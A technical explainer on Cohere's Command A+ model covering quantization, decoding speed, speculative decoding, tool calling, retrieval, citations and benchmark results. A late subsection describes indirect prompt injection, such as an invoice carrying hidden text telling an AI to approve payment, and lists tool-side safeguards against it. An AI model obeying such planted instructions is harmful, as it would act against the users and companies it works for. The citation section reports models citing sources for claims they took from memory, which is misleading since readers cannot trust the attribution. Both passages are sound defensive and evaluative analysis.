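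There is little outside evidence on Command A+ itself. When Salomone and colleagues repeated their expert-removal tests on the 16-bit version, the effects were within a few hundredths of a nat of those in the 4-bit version. Only the Spanish result changed, from a narrow pass to a narrow fail. Quantization had therefore hardly altered the roles of these experts. However, the tests measured the damage from removing experts, not how well the intact versions performed. If quantization had made the model slightly worse both with and without those experts, the measured damage could have stayed the same.

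A user of Nvidia's developer forum tested a smaller Cohere model, North Mini Code, and reported in *North Mini Code in NVFP4* that the 4-bit and 8-bit versions got identical scores on HumanEval. This is mildly encouraging for Command A+, because smaller models usually lose more quality when compressed. But HumanEval's programs are too short to reveal much about errors that build up over thousands of tokens.

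The 4-bit version could also match the 16-bit version's scores but need longer reasoning to do so. If it used 10 percent more tokens to reach the same answers, it would lose some of its speed advantage and fill its small cache sooner. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) measures this effect by giving the quantized and 16-bit versions of a model the same questions and comparing the length of their reasoning. Anyone with eight H100s can run the same test on Command A+.

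## How fast it generates text, and why

Command A+ handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In the second, called decode, it writes the rest of the output one token at a time.

During prefill, the GPU processes thousands of tokens together. It uses each weight it fetches from memory in thousands of multiplications, so the speed depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it must finish each token before starting the next. When serving a single request, it fetches the active weights again for every token and uses each weight once per fetch. Fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the computing units sit idle.

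Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a GPU can read from its memory per second, therefore limits decoding speed. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. For each token, the 16-bit version of Command A+ reads 50 gigabytes, two bytes for each of its 25 billion active parameters. The W4A4 version shrinks only the routed experts, so it reads about 31 gigabytes, 7 for those experts and 24 for everything else.

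| Model | Weights read per token | Ceiling on eight B200s | Ceiling on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning, 16-bit | 222 GB | 290 tokens per second | Does not fit |
| Command A+, 16-bit | 50 GB | 1,300 | Does not fit |
| Command A+, W4A4 | 31 GB | 2,000 | 260 |

Real speeds are far below these ceilings. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) profiled the smaller Qwen3-30B on a B200 with one request running. The model's main computations used only 12 to 15 percent of the available bandwidth, probably because fixed overhead took up most of each step.

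Long documents increase the amount of data read for each token. With a full input, the KV cache adds 4.6 gigabytes, about 15 percent on top of the W4A4 weights.

### Cohere's measurements

Cohere defines output speed as the number of tokens received per second after the model starts writing. Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token. A reasoning model's first token is usually part of its reasoning, so the user may still wait a long time for the answer.

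Cohere reported at launch that Command A+ generated text up to 63 percent faster than Command A Reasoning, with up to 17 percent less delay before the first token, at the same quantization and number of simultaneous requests. W4A4 quantization increased speed by another 47 percent and cut the delay by a further 13 percent. If these gains multiply, the W4A4 version generates text up to 2.4 times as fast as Command A Reasoning, with up to 28 percent less delay.

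Cohere ran these tests on a server with eight B200s and split every layer across all eight, so each GPU had to read only an eighth of the weights. The prompts were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, about 3,000 tokens long, and the output limit was 8,000 tokens. The minimum hardware would probably be slower, because one B200 has an eighth of that server's memory bandwidth, and two H100s together have less than one B200.

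A 63 percent gain may look small for a model that reads less than a quarter as much data per token. Fixed costs explain part of the gap. Simultaneous requests probably explain another part, because a server normally advances many requests in the same pass. A dense model reads the same 222 gigabytes however many requests share the pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, each request brings in experts of its own. If the router picked experts independently for each token, the average number in use per layer would be

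$$A(B) = N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $k$ is the number chosen per token and $B$ is the number of tokens in the pass. The fraction $1 - k/N$ is the chance that one token skips a given expert, and raising it to the power $B$ gives the chance that all of them do. With ten requests, Command A+ would use about 61 of its 128 experts and read 220 gigabytes at 16 bits, almost exactly as much as Command A Reasoning. Above that number it reads more than the dense model, although it still does far less arithmetic. A company that expects 20 or 30 simultaneous users should therefore measure the speed at that load instead of relying on Cohere's best case.

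The 47 percent gain from W4A4 is about what one would expect from the reduction in memory traffic. If Cohere used the 16-bit version as its baseline, reading 31 gigabytes instead of 50 allows a gain of at most 59 percent for a single request.

The amount of arithmetic dropped by more than three quarters, but the delay before the first token fell by much less. Even with the older model, eight B200s could in theory process 3,000 tokens in under 0.04 seconds, so scheduling and other overheads probably made up most of the delay. The improvement should be larger for a 100-page prompt.

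### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding puts the idle computing units to work during decode. A small, fast model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass:

1. The drafter proposes $K$ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes them together and computes its own probabilities at each position.
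3. The software goes through the guesses from left to right and stops at the first one it rejects, discarding everything after it.
4. The large model supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected guess or, if all the guesses passed, the token that follows them.

Suppose a supply contract ends on 31 December 2026, and the model has just written "The contract ends on". The drafter proposes "31", "December" and "2027". In one pass, the large model accepts the first two and replaces the third with "2026", producing three tokens instead of one.

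The check works in a way that preserves the large model's probabilities. In the standard method, if the drafter gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

After a rejection, the software picks a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the large model did, in proportion to $p - q$. Suppose the drafter gives "December" 80 percent and "January" 20 percent, while the large model gives them 60 and 40. The drafter proposes "December" 80 percent of the time, and the software accepts it three times out of four, so "December" is the final choice 60 percent of the time. The software replaces the rejected 20 percent with "January". Added to the 20 percent of cases in which the drafter proposed "January", that makes 40 percent, which matches the large model's probability.

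If every guess has the same chance $a$ of passing, the average number of tokens per check is

$$E = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^K = \frac{1 - a^{K+1}}{1 - a}$$

With $a$ = 0.7 and $K$ = 3, this comes to about 2.5. Longer drafts add less and less, because a late guess counts only if all the earlier ones pass:

| Drafted tokens | Average tokens per check at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
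| 7 | 3.1 |

The formula's estimates are too high for long drafts. Real acceptance rates fall with each additional guess, as the blog post *The economics of speculative decoding* points out.

The speedup is $E$ divided by the time a check takes relative to an ordinary pass. If a check takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass and yields 2.5 tokens, generation is about 1.7 times as fast. In a dense model, a check takes only slightly longer than an ordinary pass because the GPU reads all the weights either way. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (Saxena, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports at most 3 percent extra checking time on the dense Llama 3 8B, which generated text 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast with speculation.

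### Does speculation pay in a mixture-of-experts model?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the guessed tokens can use different experts, and the GPU has to fetch them all. If each token were routed independently, checking four tokens together would use about 29 of the 128 experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single token. The GPU would fetch 3.6 times as much expert data to produce perhaps 2.5 times as many tokens.

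Saxena and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested five mixture-of-experts models. Checking drafts typically took two to three times as long as an ordinary pass. With three drafted tokens, Mixtral, which has 8 large experts per layer, sped up by 39 percent on code but slowed down by 54 percent on mathematics. The researchers called speculation "unusable" in leading models of this type. They proposed software that tries several draft lengths during a request and turns drafting off when it doesn't help, which limited the worst slowdown to 5 percent.

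Their tests differed from Cohere's situation in using one workstation GPU, one request at a time and fairly small models. Also, most drafts came from n-gram matching, which copies what followed the same words earlier in the text, although they tried a trained drafter on Mixtral too. One of the five models, OLMoE, gained 33 percent from three drafted tokens. It uses 8 of 64 small experts, so its design is closer to that of Command A+ than Mixtral's is.

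*MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that mixture-of-experts models can gain more from speculation than dense ones at medium batch sizes, meaning a moderate number of simultaneous requests. At these sizes, the requests already require most of the experts to be loaded, so the guesses add few new ones. But the paper's analysis predicted small gains for a single request.

Cohere's Ekagra Ranjan examined that case in April 2026, a month before the release of Command A+. According to Plushcap's summary of Ranjan's *Why MoE models get more from speculative decoding*, neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts, so a check fetches fewer experts than it would if routing were independent. In October, Ranjan and colleagues published detailed measurements on ten mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B, which also uses 8 of 128 experts per token, adjacent tokens shared 43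 percent of their experts, compared with 6 percent under random choice. Four tokens together used 19.5 experts, compared with 29 under random choice.

Little of the reduction came from some experts being used more often than others. Accounting for those differences, while still treating the tokens as independent, lowered the estimate only to 26.9. Rejected guesses shared about as many experts with their neighbours as accepted ones did, so they did not add an unusual amount of work to the check.

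The team also found that counting the data to be fetched overstates how long a check takes. In Qwen3-30B, the experts held 67 percent of the weights used for a token but took only 33 percent of the running time on an H100. Based on the amount of data, a check should have taken about twice as long as an ordinary pass, but it took only 1.2 times as long. For Mixtral, whose experts are almost forty times as large, the estimate was much closer to the measurement. This explains much of the disagreement between the two sides. Saxena and colleagues were right about Mixtral, but their conclusion does not apply to many newer models with small experts.

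Everyone who wrote the October paper worked at Cohere, and Command A+ was not among the ten models. The amount of expert sharing between tokens also varies between models. In Qwen2-57B, adjacent tokens had only 20 percent of their experts in common, and four tokens used 24.6 experts on average, compared with 26.5 if experts were chosen at random.

For Command A+ itself, Cohere reports that speculation makes generation 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, for both text and image inputs. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. It assumes one request, 2.5 tokens per check, no cost for drafting, and a speed that depends only on the amount of data read:

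| Version | Experts used by four tokens | Data read per check | Cost relative to one token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 29, independent routing | 118 GB | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 16-bit | 19.5, as in Qwen3-30B | 87 GB | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| W4A4 | 29, independent routing | 50 GB | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| W4A4 | 19.5, as in Qwen3-30B | 42 GB | 1.3 | 1.9 |

In the 16-bit version, speculative decoding is worthwhile only if neighbouring tokens share experts. In the W4A4 version, it would be worthwhile even if they didn't, because most of the data read for a token belongs to parts of the model that every token uses. Cohere's reported speedup is therefore believable, but it isn't evidence that neighbouring tokens share experts.

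The attention design also helps. During a check, the GPU reads each stored key and value once and uses it for all the drafted tokens. According to *The economics of speculative decoding*, DeepSeek V4 Flash has a much smaller cache but does so much arithmetic on each stored number that checking extra tokens together soon takes almost as long as processing them one at a time. In Command A+, 16 query heads share each key and value, so by the same reasoning it can check about 17 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit.

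Customers on the minimum hardware, a single B200, may see a smaller speedup than Cohere did. Ranjan and colleagues found that checks usually took less time, relative to an ordinary pass, when they split a model over more GPUs, partly because each GPU then held a smaller piece of every expert. At 4 bits, an expert in Command A+ takes up about 28 megabytes. Split over eight GPUs, each piece is 3.5 megabytes, similar to Qwen3-30B's experts, but a single B200 has to handle all 28 megabytes.

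### Adapting the number of guesses

Speculation can also slow down a busy server. With 100 requests and three guesses each, one pass has to process 400 tokens. Once the GPU has no idle computing units left, every rejected guess takes time away from useful work.

Cohere's *Hardware-aware dynamic speculative decoding* (July 2026) describes a way to choose the draft length $K$ according to the load. Before deployment, Cohere runs the model with different values of $K$ and numbers of requests. For each combination, it divides the average number of tokens per check by the time the check takes. It stores the best $K$ for each load in a table, and the serving software looks up the value as the load changes.

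For a dense model, the best $K$ falls steadily as requests are added. Mixture-of-experts models behave differently, as the formula for independent routing shows:

| Simultaneous requests | Experts per layer without drafting | With three guesses per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 29 | 82 | 2.8 times |
| 16 | 82 | 126 | 1.5 times |
| 32 | 112 | 128 | 1.1 times |

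Guesses add a lot of time when there are few requests, little with a moderate number, and a lot again once arithmetic becomes the limit. Cohere's tests on Command A+ matched this pattern. The method set $K$ = 3 for most loads and $K$ = 5 between 16 and 32 requests.

The longer drafts did not make Command A+ faster than a fixed $K$ of 3. Cohere suspects the cause is the drafter, a small network of a type called EAGLE attached to the large model. Cohere had trained it to predict one step ahead but used it repeatedly to predict several, so too few of the later guesses passed. The method clearly helped only the dense Command A, which ran about 23 percent faster than with fixed drafts at 128 and 256 requests. At 256 requests, though, it was less than 2 percent faster than with no speculation.

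*The Limits of Speculation* (2026), a study from outside Cohere, suggests another limit of a table of averages like Cohere's. The time a check takes depends on which experts the tokens need, so it varies even when the load stays the same. Cohere says live measurements could update its table.

Cohere has added its speculative decoding method to vLLM, but customers don't get it automatically when they download the model. The start command in Cohere Labs' model card includes no setting for it, so anyone who copies that command should expect ordinary decoding and plan capacity without the factor of 1.5 to 1.6.

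### Speed on Cohere's API

Outside testers measure Command A+ through Cohere's own API, where Cohere chooses the hardware and many customers may share it. In tests before the May release, Artificial Analysis recorded about 281 tokens per second, faster than GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku but slower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, at 304. By late September, its figure for Command A+ had fallen to 149. More customers sharing the servers or a change in Cohere's setup could explain the drop.

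In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Command A+ at 172 tokens per second. On 3 November the firm had changed how it measures speed, so this figure does not show that the API had become faster since September. The old method measured speed only after the first token arrived, using prompts of about 10,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the new method also counts the initial wait and averages results across several kinds of work, including agent tasks.

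Users wait much longer for an answer than these speeds suggest, because the model reasons first. In November, the first token of the answer arrived after about 18 seconds, close to the median of 19 for open-weight models of similar size. In September, the model produced its first token after half a second, reasoned for 13.4 seconds, and then took 3.4 seconds to write a 500-token answer. At 149 tokens per second, the reasoning came to roughly 2,000 tokens.

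The older Command A generated only 57 tokens per second, but it finished a 500-token answer in 10.4 seconds, about seven seconds sooner than Command A+, because it does not reason first. Command A could therefore be faster for simple questions, such as what the notice period in a contract is.

Command A+ compares better on speed with other reasoning models when the work is longer. It took an average of 3.5 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, while the median for open-weight models of similar size was 13.5 minutes. This is partly because it writes less, using 53.9 million tokens for the whole set, about half the median of 104 million.

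## How it calls tools, retrieves documents and cites them

Command A+ uses tools by writing requests that the surrounding software carries out, as in the model card's sales example mentioned at the start.

### One sales question, step by step

A user asks for a sales summary for 29 September 2023. Along with the question, the software gives the model a description of each available tool. Cohere Labs recommends writing these in JSON schema, a standard way to specify which fields a piece of data must contain. The example has one tool, and a shortened version of its description looks like this:

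```json
{
  "name": "query_daily_sales_report",
  "description": "Get total sales for one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"day": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["day"]
  }
}
```

The full version adds that the date must have the form YYYY-MM-DD. The model works from this description alone, without access to the tool's code or the database. Cohere's *Basic usage of tool use (function calling)* tells developers to expect to rewrite the descriptions a few times before they work well.

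The model first writes a line of reasoning, that it will use the sales tool for that date. Then it writes the call:

```json
{"name": "query_daily_sales_report", "arguments": {"day": "2023-09-29"}}
```

In the raw output, markers separate the reasoning from the tool call. The start command in the model card turns on the vLLM parsers that use these markers to split the text. Cohere's API also returns "tool_call" as the reason the model stopped, according to Cohere's *Chat* reference page.

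The software now has four things to do:

1. Run the query with the date from the call.
2. Add the model's reasoning and its call to the conversation, with an ID for the call (here "0").
3. Add the result under the same ID. In the example, it contains total sales of 10,000 and 250 units sold.
4. Send the whole conversation to the model again.

On this second pass, the model writes a sentence with the two figures, and the exchange is over.

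Cohere's API has a beta option called strict tools, which forces every call to match the tool's description. This prevents the model from inventing a field or leaving out a required date, but a call with the wrong date would still pass. The call also doesn't identify who asked the question, so if some employees may not see sales figures, the software that runs the query has to enforce that restriction.

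### Several calls, or none

The model can write several calls in one pass if they don't depend on each other, such as two searches on different topics. Other questions need calls in sequence. Cohere's *Usage patterns for tool use (function calling)* gives the example of finding the 2023 revenue of the most valuable company in the US. The model has to identify the company before it can look up the revenue, so the software repeats the cycle of call and result until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

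Cohere's sample code for this loop sets no limit on the number of rounds. A developer should add one, because otherwise a model that keeps searching for a missing document would occupy the GPUs and fill its context window.

The model can also answer without calling a tool, as it does in Cohere's example when asked for 2 + 2. Developers can override its choice with a setting that requires a call or forbids one. If they require a call, they have to lift the requirement before the last pass, or the model can never give its answer.

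### Switching off or limiting the reasoning

Reasoning is on by default. A developer can disable it on Cohere's API by setting the "thinking" parameter to "disabled", or cap it with a token budget, according to Cohere's *Reasoning Capabilities*. When the model reaches the cap, it stops reasoning and starts its answer. Artificial Analysis measured a speed of 149 tokens per second in September. At that speed, a 500-token budget would limit reasoning to about 3.4 seconds, compared with the 13.4 seconds it took without a cap.

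Cohere recommends leaving reasoning unlimited or, if a developer sets a budget, keeping at least 1,000 tokens free for the answer. Its guide suggests a maximum budget of 31,000 tokens, but it was written for Command A Reasoning, which had an output limit of 32,000 tokens. The same rule would give a maximum budget of about 63,000 tokens for Command A+. In a task with several tool calls, each pass is a separate request, so the budget applies to each pass, not the whole task.

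The model card has no instructions for turning off reasoning in the downloaded model. Command A Reasoning had a switch for this in its chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into a prompt. Customers may want to check whether Command A+'s template has one too.

### Retrieval through the same loop

Command A+ can do retrieval-augmented generation in two ways. In the simpler one, the software searches first, then sends the model the question with the retrieved passages in a separate "documents" field. The model makes no tool call, and it cannot run another search if the passages are useless.

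In the other, search is one of the tools. The model writes the search query itself, reads the results and can reword the query and search again. Each attempt requires another pass, but the model can combine searches with other tools. To find out whether a supplier owes a penalty, it could search the contracts for the penalty clause and then query the delivery database for the dates.

Either way, the answer depends heavily on the search. Cohere sells two kinds of search model, Embed and Rerank. Embed turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search software stores these lists in advance. When a question arrives, Embed converts that too, and the software looks for the passages whose lists point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is

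$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

where $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for a passage. The result is close to 1 for a good match. A question about "penalties" can therefore find a clause about "charges for late delivery", although the two share no words.

Embed processes every passage before a question arrives, which makes the search fast but rough. Rerank then compares the question directly with each of the best candidates and ranks them by relevance. In Cohere's example, the question is about the capital of the United States, and Rerank has to put the text about Washington, D.C. above texts about the capital of Nevada, capital letters and capital punishment.

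Cohere released the current versions, Embed 5 and Rerank 5, several months after Command A+. Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter* and the release notes published with it describe a few features that matter here:

- Embed 5 can produce lists of 256 to 2,048 numbers. For a million passages, the longest lists take up 8.2 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. The shortest take up 0.26 gigabytes at 8 bits, presumably with less accurate search.
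- Rerank 5 can pick out the relevant passages within a long document, so that the software sends only those to Command A+. This leaves more room in the context window and the KV cache.
- Rerank's scores mean the same thing for different questions. A developer can set one minimum score and send nothing when no document reaches it.

The release notes list no downloadable weights for either model. A customer who runs Command A+ on its own servers has to arrange a private deployment of the search models with Cohere or use another provider's, since Command A+ accepts passages from any search system.

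### Reading the citation tags

With the setting "enable_citations" turned on, the model marks parts of its answer with their sources. In the sales example, the total appears in the raw output as `<co>10000</co: 0:[0]>`:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `<co>` | The grounding span starts here |
| `10000` | The text that the user sees |
| `</co:` | The span ends, and the list of sources follows |
| `0:` | The tool call with the ID 0 |
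| `[0]` | The first result of that call, since counting starts at zero |

A span can have several sources. Suppose the model is working out the penalty for the late supplier. Call 0 searches the contract and returns three passages: a list of definitions, a clause setting a penalty of €1,000 per day, and a clause capping it at €20,000. Call 1 queries the database and returns one record, of a delivery 12 days late. The answer might then contain

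`<co>€12,000</co: 0:[1,2],1:[0]>`

The tag lists the second and third passages from the contract search and the only record from the database. None of them contains the figure €12,000. The reader can find the three facts used to calculate it but has to repeat the multiplication to check the result.

How precisely a citation points to its source depends on how the developer divides the results. If the search tool returns a 150-page contract as a single result, the citation can refer only to the whole contract.

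Software removes the tags before the user sees the answer. Cohere's API returns each citation as a separate object with the span's text, its position in the answer and its sources, according to Cohere's *Citations for tool use (function calling)*. vLLM can produce the same objects for a self-hosted model through its version of Cohere's chat interface, but not through its ordinary OpenAI-style interface, which the card's examples use.

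Citation tags also take time to generate. Cohere's *gobindings* (2026), the documentation for its parsing library, shows a sample of raw output in which the tags around a span with one source consist of 11 pieces. If each piece is a token, 20 such citations add 220 tokens to an answer, or about 1.5 seconds at 149 tokens per second. The sample predates Command A+, whose tokenizer may use more or fewer tokens for the same tags.

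### Citing while writing or afterwards

Command A+ can write citation tags as part of its answer, with the sources already in its context window. Many other systems write the whole answer first, then add citations by looking for a passage that matches each sentence.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the best methods that cited while writing scored 94 percent for citation correctness but covered only 27 percent of the sources they should have cited. Methods that cited afterwards scored 75 percent for correctness and covered 74 percent of the sources. On ALCE, another collection, citing afterwards was better on both measures. The methods differed in more than their timing, so these results do not show which order is better.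 Adding retrieval made the biggest difference in both approaches.

Cohere's API defaults to "accurate" mode, which writes the answer first and then adds citations. "Fast" mode writes citations inline, and Cohere says they are slightly less precise. In an example from Cohere's *RAG Citations*, a user asks where the tallest penguins live. One document says that emperor penguins are the tallest, and another says that they live only in Antarctica. The sample answer in accurate mode cites a source for "Emperor penguins" and one for "Antarctica". The fast version also cites a source for "The tallest penguins", a phrase from the user's question.

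Even with inline tags, the model writes the claim before it specifies the source. In `<co>10000</co: 0:[0]>`, the source comes after the number. The opening `<co>` tag indicates that a citation will follow, but not which document it will cite.

### What a citation does not prove

VentureBeat wrote at launch that Command A+ "directly links every factual claim" to the document or database row it came from. It called this the difference between a prototype and a product for regulated industries. Cohere promises less in the model card, which says that the tags mark text the model can ground in a source but does not say that the model will tag every claim.

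Some claims in Cohere's sample answers have no citation tags. In one answer, the model explains tool use in a sentence about calling external tools and answering from the results, but it tags only the words "Tool use". A reader can guess that the source covers the rest of the sentence, but software that checks citations would have only those two words to check.

A cited source may also fail to support the span. In another sample, the model explains how to force a tool call with the "tool_choice" setting and cites a search result for that name. The result mentions parallel and multi-step calls, but not the setting. Cohere may have edited this sample by hand, since the listed positions cover nine characters, but the name has eleven. The sample illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

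The hardest failure to notice is a citation added to a statement that the model drew from its training data. For example, the model might write a tax rate it learned in training, then cite a retrieved document that happens to give the same rate. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation correct but not faithful. A citation is faithful only if its source supports the statement and also influenced the model as it wrote it.

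They tested Command R+, the 104-billion-parameter model that came before Command A, in a 4-bit version. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them without any context to other documents. Then they asked the same questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document for it in:

- 12 percent of cases (116 of 936) if the document was a random one
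- 57 percent if the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it before
- 55 percent if the model had cited it before for something else

The 12 percent figure is the most informative, because a random document could hardly support the answer, while one on the right topic might. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes chose citations by matching words, but it could not show where the answers came from. It is also weak evidence about Command A+, which is two generations newer and a reasoning model.

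Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, traced the source of the answers more directly. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the false fact, its answer must have come from the passages, and if it gave the original, the answer must have come from its training.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, cited | Claims from the passages, cited |
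|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Models with at least 3 billion parameters cited sources for remembered claims about as often as for claims they had read, so readers could learn almost nothing from a citation about where a claim had come from. The share of remembered claims grew with model size in the Qwen family. That is a reason to test much larger models like Command A+, but it is not enough to predict the share for Command A+. The share also depended on how far off the false date was. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6 percent when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was off by more than a century.

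The largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer in about a quarter of cases. It included both the date from the passage and the one it had learned in training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped internal values between the two runs to find out which ones affected the decision to cite. The decision depended a lot on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They concluded that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer. Command A+ may work differently, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small dense model that was prompted to cite, while Cohere builds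 citation into its models.

Answers from memory are probably rare when the questions are about a company's private documents, because the model never saw them in training. The risk is greater with public facts that change, such as tax rates, regulations and product specifications. If a tax rate changed after April 2025, the model might give the old rate and cite the document that contains the new one.

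Standard checking software may miss this. It uses a second model to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim, and Abbas and colleagues found that this kind of check identified remembered claims no better than chance. In their test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5 percent of the cited claims that came from the passages and for none of the 35 that came from memory. This difference is partly a result of the experiment's design, because they had removed the true value from the passages. But an outdated tax rate creates the same situation, and a plain text search for the number would catch it. The search would also flag calculated figures like the €12,000 penalty, which someone should check anyway.

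Cohere's launch post includes scores for tool use and for answering questions from company files, but none for citation quality. Customers who depend on citations will have to test them, ideally by changing a few facts in their own documents and checking whether the answers change too.

### Hostile instructions in documents

A retrieved document can contain instructions as well as facts. For example, an invoice might include an instruction in white text for any AI system that reads it to approve the payment. This is indirect prompt injection, which *NetInjectBench* (2026) describes as malicious instructions embedded in outside content such as documents, web pages or tool output. The user is not at fault and may never see the text.

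The attack is possible because the question, the developer's rules and the invoice all enter the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate them, and training can teach a model to treat them differently, but nothing in the design prevents text in a document from influencing the next tool call. Researchers have tried defences such as filtering tool results and adding firewalls. According to the overview in *NetInjectBench*, attackers who adapt to the defences have got past several of them.

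Cohere has apparently published no results for Command A+ on attacks of this kind. Neither the launch post nor the model card mentions any. The API has safety modes, which add a safety instruction to the prompt, but developers cannot yet configure them for requests that use tools or documents.

Citations help only a little against tampered documents. If someone plants a false bank account number in a document, the model may copy it and cite the document correctly. The citation would make the number easier to trace afterwards, but it would also make the answer look more trustworthy. Running the model on an air-gapped network makes it harder for an attacker to get data out, though a hijacked agent could still change records inside the network.

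Safeguards in the software that runs the tools are more dependable, because the model can output a tool call but cannot execute it. A read-only database account prevents deletions, whatever call the model outputs. For payments or outgoing emails, the software can require a person's approval and show the exact recipient and amount. Each approval slows the automation, so companies usually have to decide which actions are harmless enough to run without one.

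## How it scores on reasoning, coding and agent benchmarks

Most of Cohere's launch results compare Command A+ with its own Command A Reasoning, so they show how much Cohere improved. Buyers who want to compare Command A+ with other companies' models have to rely mainly on Artificial Analysis.

### Cohere's own tests

The table lists Cohere's launch results alongside outside measurements of the same tests. The outside figures are Artificial Analysis' component scores, as reproduced on the site of Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models.

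| Test | Command A Reasoning (Cohere) | Command A+ (Cohere) | Command A+ (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 37% | 85% | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 57% | 90% | – |
| IFBench | – | – | 74% |
| SciCode | – | – | 39% |

τ²-Bench Telecom simulates customer service at a phone company. The model acts as the service agent, and another language model plays the customer. If a customer's mobile data has stopped working, the agent may be able to correct the account, but only the customer can change a setting on the phone, so the agent has to explain what to do. Software then checks whether the connection works. The outcome decides the score, however good the conversation was.

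The four-point difference between the two Command A+ scores may come from the simulated customer. Cohere used the standard one, while Artificial Analysis always uses a particular Qwen model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With only 114 tasks, the difference could also be chance. Both scores are large improvements on 37 percent, but neither was a record. Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* quotes an outside measurement of 93 percent for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, half a year before Command A+ came out.

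In Terminal-Bench Hard, an agent types commands into a terminal to complete tasks such as modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password and setting up a web server for code. A task counts as solved only if every check at the end passes. Cohere followed the method of Artificial Analysis, which uses 44 tasks and allows the agent at most 100 steps on each. A score of 25 percent therefore means about 11 solved tasks, and 3 percent means one or two. Artificial Analysis reported that, by the end of April, the leading open-weight models had scored between 43 and 46 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 61 percent.

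Cohere gave the model each of the 30 questions from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ten times and averaged the results. The improvement from 57 to 90 percent means about ten more questions solved. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the test still covers only 30 problems. The competition took place in February 2025, before Command A+'s knowledge cutoff, so the training data may contain the questions and their solutions. The test had also become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5.2 scored almost 97 percent, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

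Cohere also reported progress in following instructions and writing code. IFBench has 294 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a set number of words. Cohere ran each prompt five times and used the "loose" marking mode, which allows small deviations such as an extra opening line. SciCode tests whether a model can write Python code to solve scientific research problems. Its 65 problems have 288 steps in total, and the model receives background notes by scientists for each step.

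### How it ranked at launch

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in use when Command A+ came out, combined ten tests. They included τ²-Bench Telecom, Terminal-Bench Hard, IFBench and SciCode. The others covered office work, long documents, factual knowledge, physics, and expert questions in many subjects. The index no longer included AIME.

Command A+ scored 37 points, the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but Artificial Analysis found it weaker than its peers in science and coding. It scored about 11 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, it scored about 76 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

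Cohere cited the 37 points in its launch post and described the model as "outperforming other leading open models", without naming them. The sentence's footnote is about the Nvidia software that Cohere used in training. Command A+ did outscore Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but not the open-weight models that led the index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the ranking as of 7 June, lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. Both had been available since April.

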